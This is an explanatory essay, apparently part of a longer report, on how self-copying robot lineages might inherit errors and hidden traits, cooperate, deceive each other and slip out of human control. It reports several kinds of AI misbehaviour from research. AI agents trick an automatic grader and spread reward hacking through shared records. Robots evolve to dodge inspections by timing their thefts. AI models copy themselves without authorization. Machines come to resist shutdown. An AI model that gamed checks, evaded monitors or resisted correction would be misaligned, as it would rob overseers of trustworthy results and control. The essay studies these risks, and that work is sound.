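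Robots that learn from one another can also spread accumulated errors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) analyzes networks of models mathematically and shows that a model's error stays under control if every model it learns from is connected, directly or indirectly, to a stable source such as natural data. In one example, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output. A desert robot could likewise pick up growing errors from a sister lineage that trained only on its own simulations. Working robots have the advantage of getting new real-world data every day, but only about the actions they try.

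*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports that filtering each generation's output through an external verifier, either a person or a better model, also prevents collapse and can improve the model at first. In the long run, though, the model converges towards the verifier's knowledge. If every lesson had to pass a test rig at the factory, the robots would eventually inherit the errors that the rig could not detect.

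### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Models can pass on some traits through training data that shows no visible sign of them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described this "subliminal learning" in language models. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they trained a student model on the sequences, and it often came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning, but generally not when teacher and student came from different base models. The proposed explanation is that when both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's.

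Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that this is different from model collapse because the student need not get worse at anything. The trait may be harmless or harmful. The conditions are also typical of a robot lineage, where parent and successor would often start from the same base network. A parent could teach only correct ways to grip a clamp and still pass on an unrelated bad habit.

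Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small add-on to the network (a method called LoRA), not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them. Its rate before training was 8.9%.

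Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get traits to pass when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, which *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued was impossible, but it was much weaker. With identical models, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any untreated student did, and among those students the probability of the target animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and less than one point. A new base network therefore seems to weaken hidden traits a lot but not reliably stop them.

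In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked whether a trait lasted through three chains of language models over ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers from its predecessor. The founders mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the untrained base model never did. After the first step, the trait faded by about 10% per generation on average. Two of the three founders were chosen because most of their output passed the study's filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

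Without the usual background instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls altogether, but measurements inside the network still showed a trace of a preference for them. An inspector who only watched a robot's behavior could miss such an inherited trait and then see it return in other circumstances. All these experiments used language models, mostly with harmless preferences, so they show that hidden inheritance is possible but not how often robots would pass on dangerous habits.

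### When copying works too well

More accurate copying reduces drift, which is gradual, unintended change, but it also preserves early mistakes. Robots that built a new generation every month and voted on the description each time could expect their first copying fault after 28 billion years, twice the age of the universe. But if their founder had a bad goal, accurate copying would pass it on to every generation.

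For example, the founder's designers might tell it to wash every panel daily, because water is plentiful when the farm opens. Forty generations later the wells are running dry, but every robot still follows the same instruction correctly. Inspectors find no fault because they compare each robot with the original design.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a much broader argument of this kind about AI that can do essentially everything human minds can. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors see things differently. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals with error correction, keep copies of the systems that interpret them, and restart from those copies if the working systems changed. They concluded that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions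 of years, and plausibly trillions, as long as nothing outside overthrew it. They did not say that this will happen.

The voting calculation shows that the copying part of the argument is sound, but it is harder to say what keeps a goal the same in a machine that learns. Write-back deliberately changes the weights, which may store a robot's goals as well as its skills. Each round of learning could then shift the goals slightly, and the error-correcting code would preserve the shift. Storing the goals separately as locked text would keep the words the same, but a changing network would still have to interpret them. A lineage could therefore keep an outdated instruction to wash the panels daily while its idea of what counts as clean slowly changes.

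Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting from a stored copy. This would stop the drift, but it would also erase what the robots had learned since the copy was made, unless someone could separate those lessons from the changes in goals, which nobody can yet do reliably for a large network.

Designers could at least make mistakes reversible by saving every version of the description. A thousand generations at 125 gigabytes each would take 125 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. If someone found that a rule had been wrong since the twelfth generation, they could compare that generation's version with the one before it to see what had changed. A mistake in the founder would be harder to find this way, because every version would contain it.

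## How a population of copied machines might organise itself

A saved history of every version is useful only if somebody reads it. A population of robots has to decide who reads it, who builds the next robot and who gets the last spare motor. Human societies settle such questions through institutions, many of which depend on humans growing up slowly.

Robots that load a finished controller would not need schools or apprenticeships. Diplomas and licenses exist because nobody can inspect a surgeon's knowledge directly. An inspector could test one robot controller and approve every exact copy of it, though each new body would still need its own inspection. Employers pay human experts well partly because a replacement may take ten years to train. If an expert robot were destroyed, the population would lose a body and whatever the robot had learned since its last write-back, which would be at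 most a month's experience if write-backs were monthly.

Nobody has observed a society like this, so any account of it is partly guesswork. But instant competence would leave several familiar problems in place:

| What stays scarce or different | Example in the desert | How humans deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Ten robots need the same kit of chips and motors | Budgets, markets, rationing |
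| Manufacturing time | A robot that spends a month building cleans no panels | Schedules, wages |
| Experience | Only the robots on the north side have seen a flood | Reports, meetings, expert advice |
| Owners | Two companies' robots draw on the same well | Property, contracts, courts |

The robots might do without schools but still need something like a budget and a court. These might not look much like ours. Anthropic notes that people designed today's institutions for people, assuming that oversight at human speed is enough. It expects some institutions to become agent-only where AI agents are faster or cheaper.

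### Would copies help one another?

Robots built from one description might seem certain to cooperate. Evolutionary biology supports part of this idea. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors an act that helps another animal at a cost to the helper. The condition is

r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses and b is what the other animal gains, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related.

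Suppose a desert robot gives away parts that it could have used to build 3 successors, and the robot that receives them can build 5 more. If the two are exact copies, their relatedness, r, is 1, so r times the benefit, b, is 5. That is more than 3, so selection favors giving. If they were related like human siblings, r would be 0.5 and r × b only 2.5, so selection would favor keeping the parts. Exact copies build successors that carry the same description, so giving the parts away produces 5 robots with that description instead of 3.

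Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or split it among the other seven, and its neural network made the choice. The team set the benefit (b) and cost (c) through the sizes of the rewards, and controlled relatedness (r) by varying the number of clones in each group. For each of 25 combinations of relatedness and cost, they ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots through 500 generations.

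Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and stayed rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others. Altruism evolved even though each robot's network had only 33 connections and the robots had no memory of past encounters and no way to recognize relatives.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar result. Simulated robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help their partners often. Robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance, so they were actively withholding help.

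Because Waibel and colleagues' robots could not recognize relatives, selection for helping depended on the group's average relatedness, r. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, two robots picked at random are clones of each other 75% of the time, so r is 0.75. With b = 5 and c = 3, selection favors helping if r is above 0.6, as it is here. If a second, unrelated outsider replaces one of the clones, r falls to about 0.54, so two robots from other lineages could be enough to turn selection against helping in a team of eight.

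Hamilton's rule measures relatedness relative to the population average, as Waibel and colleagues explain. If every robot had the same description, selection would have no variation to act on, and the robots would stay as generous or selfish as their designers had made them. The rule therefore predicts cooperation among copies that compete with other lineages, but makes no prediction about a completely uniform population.

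Cooperation can fail to evolve even among close relatives. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes simulated robots that could hunt hares or cooperate to hunt stags. The experimenters paired every robot with its own clone and started with populations that hunted hares. Only 4 of the 30 populations evolved the cooperative strategy.

Identical copies can also come into conflict because they have different jobs or information. Suppose two desert robots, one in the east and one in the west, need the same spare motor. Each has measured the wear on only its own joints, so each concludes that its own need is more urgent. They could settle this by exchanging measurements if both care about the whole farm. But if their shared instructions tell each robot to maximize the output of "your section", the same words give them different goals. Hamilton's rule doesn't predict whether two particular robots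 will agree, because it describes which traits spread over generations.

### Honest and misleading signals

Exchanging measurements helps only if the robots report them honestly. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, studied when honest signals evolve. They simulated 100 colonies of ten robots. Each colony had an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. The robots could flash a blue light that others could see. Flashing used no energy, but a robot that flashed near the food could attract competitors, and only eight of the ten could feed at once.

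The team compared colonies of clones with colonies of unrelated robots. They also compared choosing the best 20% of individual robots as parents with choosing parents from the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations.

Useful signals evolved when the colonies consisted of clones and the team selected whole colonies. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots flashed near the food, and others generally came to the light. In the other eight, they flashed near the poison, and others generally stayed away. Flashing near the food worked better, averaging a score of about 260, compared with 197 for flashing near the poison. But none of the populations that flashed near the poison switched in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signal while the others kept their old response would have misled them.

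When the robots were unrelated and the team selected individuals, misleading signals evolved. Robots flashed when they were far from the food, and others still tended to approach the light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the team had disabled. The misleading signals probably evolved because early robots flashed at random and gathered around the food. Most of the light came from there, so robots evolved to approach light, and those that flashed elsewhere could then draw competitors away.

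Unrelated robots also evolved useful signals when the team selected whole colonies. Designers might therefore get honest reports from unrelated robots by rewarding the group. If the desert farm gave kits to the sites that produced the most electricity, robots would have less reason to mislead their neighbors than if it gave kits to the most productive individuals. All the evolution took place in simulation, but the team later loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved the same way.

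Robots can also compete by withholding information. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) used a similar simulation with unrelated robots and individual selection. At first the robots' light revealed where the food was, and it was most informative in generation 16. The robots then evolved to flash less, especially near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never flashed there.

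Yet the robots never completely stopped giving information away, and about 11% still flashed more than half the time when near the food. As the light became less informative, other robots paid less attention to it. A robot that flashed near the food then attracted fewer competitors, so selection against flashing weakened.

The same pressure could affect write-back. A robot that discovered a faster way to clean panels might build more successors if it kept the method within its own lineage. This could happen without any robot understanding the advantage, because lineages that happened to share less would leave more robots. The robots in these experiments had very simple networks, and "deception" means only that their signals misled others.

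### Traditions among robots

Robots from different manufacturers might be unable to load each other's weights, but they could still learn by watching. *On Embodied Memetic Evolution and the Emergence of Behavioural Traditions in Robots* (Winfield and Erbas, 2011) describes experiments on this with two and four real robots. The robots took turns performing a "dance", a short sequence of turns and straight lines, while another robot watched through its camera, worked out the movements and stored its own version. The researchers did not let the robots send each other their movements directly.

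In one trial, both robots started with the same triangular dance. The first copy scored only 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and looked more like a figure of eight. The next robot copied that figure of eight with a score of 0.94. The robots picked dances at random from memory, so as good copies of the figure of eight accumulated there, they picked it more often and it came to dominate. The figure of eight did not reappear in repeat trials, so groups that start with the same dance can end up with different ones.

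Winfield and Erbas define an artificial tradition as a lasting, measurable difference between groups of robots whose behaviors have common ancestors. They thought it was too early to draw general conclusions about how traditions emerge, and the trials were short. The dances also had no use, so usefulness does not explain why the figure of eight spread.

Being easy to copy helped a dance spread. Erbas, Bull and Winfield tested three sizes of memory with four real robots in *On the Evolution of Behaviours Through Embodied Imitation*. Robots that remembered only the last dance they had seen quickly lost the original shapes, and most runs ended with very simple movements. With larger memories, dances emerged that the robots could copy accurately, partly because those dances had no short moves for the camera to miss.

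Robots with unlimited memory ended up with an average of 3.9 groups of closely related dances per run. Robots that remembered five dances averaged 2.8 groups, and the groups were larger. Forgetting seems to have helped the robots settle on shared behavior, though the difference is modest and there were only ten runs of each kind.

Copying errors can be useful when the behavior has a purpose. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, report that robots learned a task faster when they combined imitation with their own trial and error, and sometimes faster still when they imitated badly. They also propose that robots could tell each other stories. One robot would simulate an action, such as turning left into a wall, and describe it in speech, and the other would run the same action in its own simulator. Desert robots from different manufacturers might be able to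 use such stories to pass on the reason for a gentle grip, even if they could not exchange weights.

### One shared store or many lineages

Robots that can exchange weights could all load their knowledge from one shared store, or each lineage could keep its own. Suppose 1,000 robots either use one store or belong to 20 separate lineages of 50:

| | One shared store | 20 separate lineages |
|---|---|---|
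| A useful discovery reaches | All 1,000 robots at the next update | The finder's lineage, unless others copy it |
| A harmful lesson reaches | All 1,000 robots | At most 50, unless others copy it |
| Differences between robots | Shrink with each update | Tend to grow |
| Who decides what is written back | Whoever runs the store | Each robot, or the lineage's owner |

Separate lineages make it less likely that a bad lesson disables the whole population, though they do not necessarily reduce the average damage. Suppose 1,000 robots either share one store of lessons or are split into 20 lineages of 50, each with its own store. Each store independently has a 2% chance per year of accepting a lesson that disables every robot using it. Both arrangements lose an average of 20 robots a year. With one store, there is a 2% chance each year of losing all 1,000. With 20 stores, there is a 33% chance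 that at least one lineage fails, but almost no chance that all of them do. The population can rebuild after losing 50 robots, but losing all 1,000 would leave no working robots to build replacements.

As with voting on copies of the description, this protection depends on the lineages failing independently. If all 20 use the same chip or started from the same faulty network, one problem could disable them all.

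A shared store can spread a bad lesson quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 AI agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had solved 37 correctly, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and in the next 27 minutes they used it to get false solutions to the other 34 problems accepted. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the trick under competitive pressure. Robots could exchange lessons just as quickly as these software agents did.

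Sharing less can preserve variety among the robots. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a 2022 review, reports that robots in a swarm can do better by exchanging small amounts of information than by copying one another. Small exchanges let them combine strategies already present in the population. Favoring unusual behavior can reduce performance at first but help the swarm find better methods later. The desert lineages might therefore exchange individual lessons and test each one, instead of replacing their whole controllers. This would also help preserve the few robots that explore for the rest.

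Someone or something still has to decide which lessons to accept. The robots could vote, but voting helps less when the voters are copies. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Identical copies looking at the same evidence all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 90% of the time, however many of them vote. A vote is more useful if the robots have seen different things, but then the only robot that has handled old clamps could be outvoted by nine that have not. Averaging the robots' weights can dilute its lesson in much the same way.

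A shared store of knowledge might give the robots less reason to compete to be parents. In separate lineages, the robot that receives a kit also passes its knowledge to the robot it builds. With a shared store, every new robot loads the same knowledge, whichever robot builds it. However, whoever controlled the store would have far more influence.

Sharing can also change which robots count as relatives. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots in socially learning swarms can give up some of their own chances of survival to help the robots they share information with. Two desert robots with different parents might therefore behave like close relatives if they had loaded the same controller.

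### Bad habits spread between contemporaries

Robots could pick up behavior from one another even without changing their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid published 17 experiments on this in AI agents, with about 20,000 agent sessions in total. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong answer. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem.

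Most of the experiments used copies of one OpenAI model. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record. Of the agents that saw it, 34% cheated, since they could still use it to pass the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

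Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. None of the work was labeled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

Another experiment is closer to inheritance. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% in the comparison group. In this case, written notes passed on much less of the habit than a continued conversation did.

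The experiments show that identical controllers can behave very differently depending on what they have just seen. Because the agents' weights never changed, the experiments do not show that a robot would pass cheating on to its successors. If a robot wrote its recent behavior back into its description, however, a temporary influence could become permanent. Vaid leaves open whether the influence would also become permanent when a cheat enters a shared memory or training data.

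The results also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents that joined in some recent incidents outside the laboratory may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would make the behavior seem more contagious than it was. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw.

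For the desert robots, this suggests keeping failed or forbidden methods out of the record that working robots read. But a record of failures also stops successors from repeating them. The store could keep the full record for inspection and give working robots only a description of what went wrong, without a method they could copy. Nobody has tested whether this would work.

### Clans and firms made of copies

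In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of copied minds called "ems", which are computer models of scanned human brains that can do useful work. All the ems copied from one person form a clan, according to a review on the blog Computational Complexity (2016). In a passage quoted by a reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few firms now dominate each type of product.

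A clan could also share a reputation. If one desert robot broke a customer's panels, the customer would have good reason to distrust its copies. This distrust would give the clan a reason to correct its members. It would also punish robots that had since learned to avoid the mistake, so a customer would need to know which version of the controller each robot had.

Strong loyalty within a clan could harm everyone else. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that modern institutions give up some advantages of close family cooperation to gain flexibility and specialization. He expects societies of ems to be wary of clans for the same reason. A lineage that controlled both the kit warehouse and the repair shop, for example, might favor its own members. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculation about human clones, adds that clans might accumulate trade secrets, which would push them to become institutions.

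Each clan of ems is copied from a person, and every copy remembers that person's childhood, education and decades of ordinary human relationships. A robot lineage might have no such background, so Hanson's predictions about loyalty may not apply to it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, imagines companies in which AI systems do every job, including management. His *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that their main advantage would come from copying. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that worked well together. A central AI would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned. Successful firms could also copy themselves, which human companies cannot do because people cannot be copied.

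Firms made up of copied machines might become very large. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because repeatedly finding and negotiating with outsiders is expensive. If copies can exchange knowledge almost perfectly, a firm can do more work internally before hiring outsiders becomes cheaper. Patel is only "25% sure" that the account is roughly right.

Parts of Patel's essay fit robots poorly. Patel assumes that another worker needs only computing power, but another robot also needs motors, a battery and weeks in a workshop. He also expects AI workers to share the firm's aims and almost never miscommunicate. Vaid's results make this doubtful, because copies of one model followed or broke the same rule depending on what their teammates had done. A central AI would have to detect such differences before it absorbed what the copies had learned, or it would spread the bad habits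 as well.

Patel thinks a firm needs more than internal planning; it also needs an outside measure of success, which markets provide through profits and losses. Shareholders could still have trouble judging the firm, because its AI managers would know far more about the business. For the desert robots, an electricity meter at the edge of the farm could provide an outside measure. It would soon expose robots that reported clean panels without cleaning them, but not slow damage such as scratched glass.

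## Whether such a population would leave human control

People control a population of robots as long as they can stop it, change what the robots do and decide how many more get built. Metering the farm's electricity helps only if somebody outside can act on the reading. People could lose control even if no robot plotted against them. Selection might favor robots that are harder to stop, or people might hand over one job after another because it was profitable, until they could no longer take the jobs back.

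### The argument from selection

The best-known evolutionary argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He writes mainly about software, but most of the argument carries over to robots. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, which are enough for natural selection to act on any population: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that variants with weaker constraints will usually spread faster, so the most influential machines will tend to be selfish. By "selfish" he means only that a machine's behavior helps it spread at the expense of others, with or without intent.

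Error correction could keep the desert robots' description free of random changes almost forever, which would leave selection very little to act on. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that most computer viruses multiply without evolving because nothing makes the copies differ. But write-back restores variation, because each robot learns something different and its owner may also adjust it.

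Machines that copy their weights almost certainly meet the requirement for inheritance, and Hendrycks notes that even imitation would be enough. Boudry and Friederich object that machines also borrow from machines other than their parents. When improvements spread between lineages, the lines of descent mix and selection has much less effect. A shared store of lessons would mix them the most, and selection could then act on the lessons instead of the robots. A trick that raised measured output would spread through the store whether or not it helped the robots clean panels.

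Some robots will also build more successors than others if the kits of chips and motors go to the most productive ones. Selection requires differences in reproduction that come from the robots' own traits, so an owner could prevent it by giving every robot the same number of kits. But the owner would give up a lot by doing this, because the best workers would then multiply no faster than the worst.

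The claim about constraints is the most disputable. Hendrycks compares an AI agent that follows the rule "don't break the law" with one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The less constrained agent can do everything the other can, and a few more things besides, so it will generally do better. In the desert, suppose one robot in 100 has learned to take motors from the warehouse without waiting for a person's approval, and so builds 10% more successors than the rest. After n generations, the share of impatient robots is

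1.1^n / (1.1^n + 99)

This comes to 2.6% after 10 generations, 54% after 50 and 99% after 100. They would become the majority in 49 years at one generation a year, or in less than five years at one every five weeks, the rate Feynman hoped for with the Autofac.

Hendrycks concludes that a careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because machines from less careful developers will outcompete its own. The calculation assumes, though, that nobody monitors how motors leave the warehouse.

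### Breeding machines like livestock

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that machines could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, but breeders kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. The result of selection depends on who selects, so people are domesticating machines as long as they decide which ones get copied. In Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here — but don’t worry about an uprising* (2021), the roboticist Alan Winfield likewise compares his team's project to the artificial selection that farmers have practiced for millennia, and says he means "breeding robots" literally.

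Even fairly weak selection by people can outweigh a modest advantage. Suppose inspectors scrap a fraction d of the impatient robots' successors and none of the others. The impatient robots then gain ground only if

1.1 × (1 − d) > 1

If the inspectors catch just one in ten, the left side is 0.99 and the impatient robots slowly disappear.

Competition between companies need not undermine this kind of selection. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers and regulators punished accidents. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and its designers understand much less about how it works. But plant and animal breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity,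 and they still produced useful crops, though occasionally a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

Domesticated machines are not always safe, either. An army could select robots for killing, just as some people breed dogs for fighting.

### When the breeding reply stops holding

The comparison with livestock works only while people control reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates go feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that machines reproducing without human control would probably resist being switched off after many generations of competing for resources. They illustrate this by quoting a thought experiment from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off ten thousand square miles and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to print offspring.

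The desert robots are nearly feral from the start. Each one carries the description and tools for building a successor, and decides when to build. People still supply the kits, which limits the number of successors. But if nobody checks which robots use the kits, people are supporting the population without selecting which robots reproduce. House cats live in much the same way, fed by people who mostly don't choose which cats mate, and biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated.

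In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, but they find breeding much less reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, attributes this mainly to what people select for. Farmers chose traits that had no effect on their ability to control the animals, whereas developers select machines for intelligence, which could help a machine deceive people or escape.

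They also warn that any imperfect control favors whatever gets around it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose a few of the impatient desert robots learn to take motors only on the day after the monthly stock count, so that inspectors catch one in 50 of them instead of one in ten. Their advantage is 1.1 × 0.98, or about 1.08 per generation, and they spread. The inspections mostly remove the robots that are easier to catch, and for a while the inspectors' records would show theft falling.

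Inspectors could also miss dangers just because they are rare. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) objects that breeders can judge a complex machine only by its behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. For example, a new controller might cause a serious accident once every 100,000 robot-days. A test lasting 1,000 robot-days would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, but a fleet of 100,000 robots with that controller would have about one accident a day.

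In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs that no human can beat are no harder to control than weak ones. He also thinks that having many breeders is safer than it sounds. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs in many different directions, so their choices did not all produce the same dangerous animal.

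The chess example applies less well to robots that build their own successors. A chess program never got more copies of itself by obtaining materials or staying switched on, but these robots must do both to reproduce. If the robots that did both most persistently built the most successors, people could select for that persistence while thinking they were selecting for clean panels.

A machine that understood how people chose which machines to copy could pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would do so only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a good reply to stories about scheming machines, but it doesn't cover the robots that avoid the stock count. They need no plan, because the ones that happen to take motors on the right day leave more successors.

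Boudry expects some software to go feral sooner or later, by accident or through malice, and thinks such agents should probably be illegal. He expects the fight against them to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He concedes that humans wiped out several species of large animals, though those animals had no allies as clever as the hunters.

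Müller and colleagues note that AI models have already copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. A robot can't copy its body that way. Each copy takes weeks of work, a steady supply of power and a crate of parts, and the finished robot is a large metal object in one place. A feral robot population should therefore be much easier to find and stop in its early stages than feral software, unless somebody with land and money wanted to protect it.

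### Handing over control because it pays

People could also lose control more slowly, without any machine escaping or disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, both because people vote and choose what to buy and because these institutions can't run without them. About 60% of American national output goes to labor, and consumers, who mostly get their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

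If machines did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Every step towards this outcome benefits whoever takes it, because a company that lets machines make its decisions beats competitors that wait for human approval, and a country that automates its army gains an advantage over countries that don't.

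Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. For example, if a government taxed the owners of robots and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little influence over what the economy is for. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

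This argument doesn't require robots that build robots, but they would remove one of the last reasons to need people. An AI system that can plan a power station still depends on electricians, miners and truck drivers, who can go on strike. Forethought expects a period in which AI directs human manual workers, before robots replace most of them. People would by then have lost control of many decisions, but the economy would still need their labor. A system of factories and robots that could copy itself would end that dependence. Forethought adds that the first country to build such a system might gain a decisive military advantage, so its rivals would have a strong reason not to wait.

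Inherited knowledge would remove another safeguard, people's ability to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think machines will take over a job, even before the machines can do it. Suppose technicians work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. If the trade stops taking trainees, half of the technicians will be gone in 20 years and all of them in 40. The robots would lose almost no knowledge when an old machine breaks down. Eventually the only complete record of how to run the solar farm might be in neural networks that no person could read. The owner could still switch the robots off, but that would cut the power to the nearby hospital.

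People might resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and feedback loops only make things worse. In reality, people might strike, ban products, vote for new parties or riot, possibly well before the machines arrived. The expectation of being replaced could cause upheaval, just as a rumor that a bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

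Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that states with automated police could stop protests early. Jedlička is probably right that the path would be much less smooth than they describe. But a strike works only against an employer that needs workers, so resistance would be most effective before robots could build and maintain one another. The sooner robots could do this, the less time people would have to use their bargaining power.

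### Would it be bad if machines took over?

In his 1863 letter, Samuel Butler expected machines to domesticate people, who would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would probably treat us well, for much the same reasons that we look after horses, but he still called for the destruction of every machine.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was far more cheerful about this prospect in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would carry our culture forward after we had faded away. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, also welcomes the prospect. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he predicts that an AI civilization will set its own goals and spread across the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. He says humans will not remain "the crown of creation" but can find beauty in being part of a larger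 process toward greater complexity.

Robots that start out in a desert might compete with us for metal and sunlight, even though most resources are in space, as Schmidhuber also points out. Earth's supplies would be the closest, and the robots would need a lot of them to build their first rockets.

In a 2019 paper on how a society of machines might keep the peace, the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa made a more practical case. He argued that computer-based agents could avoid the conflicts that humans can't, because a common system could manage their goals and assure each agent that the others' goals were acceptable. Such a system would be hard to build, since even copies of a single model behaved differently in Vaid's experiments.

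Kulveit and colleagues would count even a comfortable succession as a catastrophe if it were permanent, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Schmidhuber's argument also has a gap, since greater complexity need not be good. A galaxy full of robots cleaning solar panels might be extremely complex without being valuable. Moravec's comparison with children has a similar weakness. Human children usually pick up their parents' language, jokes and loyalties during a long childhood, while a robot built ready for work might inherit a thorough knowledge of its job and nothing else that its makers cared about.

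Much depends on whether the machines would have experiences and what they would value. Selection for productivity guarantees neither experiences nor any particular values. If the machines did have experiences, people would also have obligations to them. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Robot Evolution* that people may come to regard evolving robots as a form of life, and ask whether shutting down a whole population would then be more like switching off a machine or killing an animal.

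### Limits on reproduction and inheritance

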